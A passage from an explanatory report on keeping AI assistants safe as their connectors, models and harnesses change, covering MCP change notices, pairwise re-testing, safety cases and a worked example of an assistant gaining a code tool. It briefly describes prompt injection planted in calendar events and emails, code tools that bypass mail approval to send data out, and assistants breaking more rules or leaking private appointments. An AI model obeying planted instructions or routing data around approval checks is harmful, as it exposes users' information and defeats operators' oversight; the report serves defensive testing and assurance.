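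Pausing to ask the user avoids some of this waste, but servers may not keep items such as a basket indefinitely. The MCP specification suggests that servers state how long they keep them, and gives 24 hours of inactivity as an example. If the user answers two days later, the basket may be gone and the assistant has to fill a new one. The protocol lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input. The assistant then repeats the call with the answer and a record of the call's progress. This mechanism covers only a server's questions about its own call. When two servers conflict, the harness has to ask the user and keep track of the whole task.

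A harness can also reduce the damage by running the checks earlier. In the meeting example, the assistant could draft the email and submit it to the check before changing the event. This works when the assistant knows all its steps in advance. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to do all the tasks due today in a to-do app. The assistant can't know which tools it will need until it has read the list, and it may have completed three tasks before a check blocks the fourth.

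## Checking an AI assistant again when its tools change

A developer who has found and resolved the conflicts in an AI assistant knows how it behaves with one set of tools, one model and one harness. Changing any of these alters the text the model reads or how it responds, so the old test results may no longer apply.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that a model becomes less able to refuse harmful requests when its input includes tool specifications, so a refusal rate measured in plain chat doesn't apply to an assistant with tools. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues more broadly that a model may comply with its rules under one combination of tools and monitoring but not under another. Microsoft found that an extension that consistently improved results on its own could make them worse when used with just one other extension, though its guide gives no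 figures.

### How often the parts change

The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the assistant, makes some changes deliberately, such as adding or removing a connector. Others make the rest: a remote server's developer can edit a tool's description, and the harness's developer can change how the harness ranks tools. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that a model provider can replace a model without changing its name.

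Connectors change often. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them, or 37 per cent. Developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and added 1,686 tools, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools that could change data. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it has a reason to stress them, and its count doesn't show how many affected an assistant's behaviour. At that rate, an operator with 15 randomly chosen connectors could expect five or six to change in six weeks.

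### Who gets told

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server may change its list of tools at any time. A server that has declared that it sends notices of such changes should send one when its list changes. Since the July 2026 revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server must not send these notices unless the assistant's software has asked for them. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, only 226 of the 1,470 servers declared that they could send them.

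The notice contains no details. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a developer changes a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it". The assistant now has a new way to send information out, but the notice is the same as it would be for a corrected spelling mistake. To find out what changed, the software has to fetch the list again and compare it with an old copy. It can also do this without a notice. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires every tool list to include a freshness time (five minutes in the specification's example), after which software can fetch the list again.

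These notices go to the software, and the operator may never learn of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically refreshes the server's tools when it receives one. The model may therefore use a new description before any person has read it. Anthropic's guide to connectors doesn't mention telling an organisation's owners when a connector's tools change.

ChatGPT handles custom servers differently. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that once an administrator approves a server for a workspace, ChatGPT keeps a snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews them. New actions start switched off, and ChatGPT displays edits to existing actions beside the earlier version. But it doesn't notify administrators of changes to review, and calls can fail if the server no longer matches the snapshot.

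Other companies sell the missing alert. MintMCP's *tool change notifications* describes a service that sends an administrator a message and a comparison when a connector's tools change. Under one setting, new tools work immediately, and the administrator's sign-off only records that someone looked at the change. Under the other, which MintMCP recommends for connectors run by third parties, new tools stay off until the administrator enables them.

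Neither a snapshot nor a notice shows a change in the server's program. If the author of a calendar tool makes it email the guests but doesn't change its description, the list stays the same and the server sends no notice. MCP notices also don't cover the model or the harness, so the operator depends on their makers to announce those changes.

### Testing only the new pairs

After a change, testing only the pairs of connectors that it affects takes the fewest runs. Adding a sixteenth connector creates 15 new pairs, one with each existing connector, and brings the total from 105 to 120. In general, adding one connector to n others creates n new pairs out of n(n+1)/2, a share of 2/(n+1), or 12.5 per cent here. At 299 runs per pair, as in the earlier calculation, testing the new pairs takes 4,485 runs, compared with 35,880 for all the pairs.

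An edit to one of sixteen connectors affects 15 pairs. Retesting only the affected pairs saves less work when several connectors change together. If five of fifteen connectors change before the next round of tests, 60 of the 105 pairs include at least one changed connector. A new model or a new way of ranking tools affects every pair, so all of them need retesting.

The shortcut also assumes that the old connectors still work together as before. Adding call waiting could invalidate a proof about automatic callback even though nobody had edited callback, and adding an AI tool can invalidate old results in the same way. The model may call the new tool instead of one that used to handle the request. The new tool's definitions may push another tool's description out of the context window. It may also supply the missing step between two tools that were harmless together without it. Zheng and colleagues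 made assistants break more rules by adding a few skills to each pool, without changing the existing skills. They chose those additions to cause trouble, so a typical connector would probably do less harm.

Removing a connector creates no new pairs of tools, but it can still change behaviour because the assistant may do the same job another way. If someone has already tested the remaining set of tools with the same model and harness, the old results apply, but otherwise they may not.

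A tester can cover part of this gap by repeating a sample of old tasks with all sixteen connectors installed. The tester needs 59 runs of a task to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs. Twenty old tasks therefore take 1,180 runs, which brings the total to 5,665, less than a sixth of the number needed to test every pair again. The sample may miss rarer failures and will miss any that affect only the tasks left out.

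### Recording the tools in a safety case

To decide which tests to repeat, an operator needs a record of which conclusions depend on which parts of the assistant. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power keep such a record in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant's emails to colleagues leave out private appointments". The evidence might be 299 test runs in which no email to a colleague mentioned a private appointment. The argument links the evidence to the claim, here by reasoning that the test runs resemble everyday use.

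That argument relies on the unstated assumption that the assistant in everyday use has the same tools as the one tested. In traditional engineering, a safety case stays largely settled until the design changes. Lee and colleagues explain that owners of AI systems often can't freeze the configuration they have checked, because another company maintains the model and can update it without notice. They propose patterns for building safety cases, including one for systems that keep changing, and want the claims in a safety case linked to live measurements.

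*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an assessment of each proposed change, a plan for repeating tests and an updated safety case afterwards. It also suggests introducing changes to a few systems first, because the full effect of changing a learned component can be hard to determine. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that a safety case for an AI agent should track changes in its assumptions and the events that would invalidate it.

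An operator could write the assumption about tools into the case as a short record:

- the name, description and inputs of every tool, with a fingerprint, a code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it;
- the exact version of the model;
- the version of the harness, its permissions and its settings for searching and ranking tools;
- a date after which the evidence expires.

Each claim would list the entries it depends on. A program could then fetch the current tool lists every day, recompute the fingerprints and suspend any claim that depends on an entry whose fingerprint has changed. MCP recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time, which helps a little.

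The operator also needs a rule for what happens while a claim is suspended. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* describes one for AI programs that check code before release. When the evidence, the model's context or the policy changes, the system redoes its assessment, and a pending release can wait for the result. If the result doesn't arrive in time, the operator's policy determines whether to block the release or allow it as a recorded exception.

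A fingerprint can't detect a new program behind an old description, or a new model behind an old name. The expiry date is meant to cover those cases by making the operator repeat the sample of old tasks even when nothing appears to have changed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) warns that if an AI agent does the checking, changes to models and tools can affect the checker too.

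### What current rules ask for

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest requirement to reassess a model after it gains tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign the Code must write a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include "access to additional tools" and changes in how other systems use the model. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

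This is close to treating the tool set as an assumption, but the chapter concerns large-scale risks and applies to companies that provide the models. Its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 of those companies to have obligations under it. The chapter doesn't require a company that adds a connector to its office assistant to test anything.

The platforms' own instructions leave most of this work to the operator. OpenAI asks workspace administrators to test a custom connection before publishing it and makes them responsible for checking that it is suitable. Its page explains that a conversation can use several connectors, but neither that page nor Anthropic's guide to connectors describes testing a new one alongside the others. Microsoft's guide to conflicts advises repeating tests of combinations regularly, since authors edit their descriptions and harnesses change how they rank tools. Microsoft's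 2025 survey also asks server developers to publish which models and assistants they tested with and any known incompatibilities. An operator could use that information as evidence in a safety case, although it wouldn't cover the operator's other connectors.

### An office assistant that gains a code tool

Suppose a company's assistant has a calendar connector and a mail connector, and the harness asks the user before the assistant sends an email or changes the calendar. The company then adds a connector that runs code on the user's computer. Two of the three pairs of connectors are new, so testing only the new pairs saves little work. The table gives five claims from an invented safety case.

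| Claim | Support before the change | After the change | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail tool sends nothing without the user's approval | The harness asks before each call | Survives | Nothing, if the setting is still on |
| The assistant can't open a colleague's mailbox | The mail server checks the user's login | Survives only if the code can't reach other people's logins | Try to read stored logins from the code tool |
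| Nothing leaves the company without the user's approval | Every tool that could send anything needed approval | Lapses | Run code in a sandbox without internet access, then try to connect from inside it |
| A stranger's text can't cause code to run | No tool could run code | Lapses | Make the harness block code once the assistant has read text from outsiders, then test the block |
| Emails about a moved meeting leave out private appointments | 299 runs with calendar and mail | Suspended | Repeat the runs with all three connectors installed |

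The first and third claims sound alike, but only the first still holds. The harness still asks before each use of the mail tool, but a program run by the new connector could upload the same information to a website without using mail. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at the software company Zup had this problem with their coding assistant. Blocking one kind of tool wasn't enough when another offered the same ability, so they had to write safety rules for the whole set of tools. They found the tool for running commands both the most useful and the most dangerous.

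The fourth claim lapses because the assistant now has the combination of tools that LayerX exploited with a calendar event. A tester could plant instructions in an event and in an email and run each case 299 times, for 598 runs in total. But these runs could still miss a rare failure, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A block in the harness gives stronger evidence because the test result doesn't depend on what the model chooses. The tester can put text from an outsider into the context, request a code run directly and check that the harness refuses it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* similarly recommends that the model only propose actions and that something outside it authorise them. However, the block would also stop the assistant from running a script that a customer had emailed, even if the user asked it to.

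The fifth claim needs new runs because its evidence was about the model's behaviour. Given a code tool, the model might write a script that builds the email from the whole week's calendar, including the medical appointment. Neither the sandbox nor the block on outsiders' text would prevent this, since the appointment is the user's own and the email goes out through the mail tool. The harness would still ask the user to approve the email, but someone accustomed to approving such messages may not read it closely.

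The company can leave the code connector switched off until the tests are finished. The assistant's tools then match the old record, and all five claims remain valid as long as the model and harness haven't changed either.
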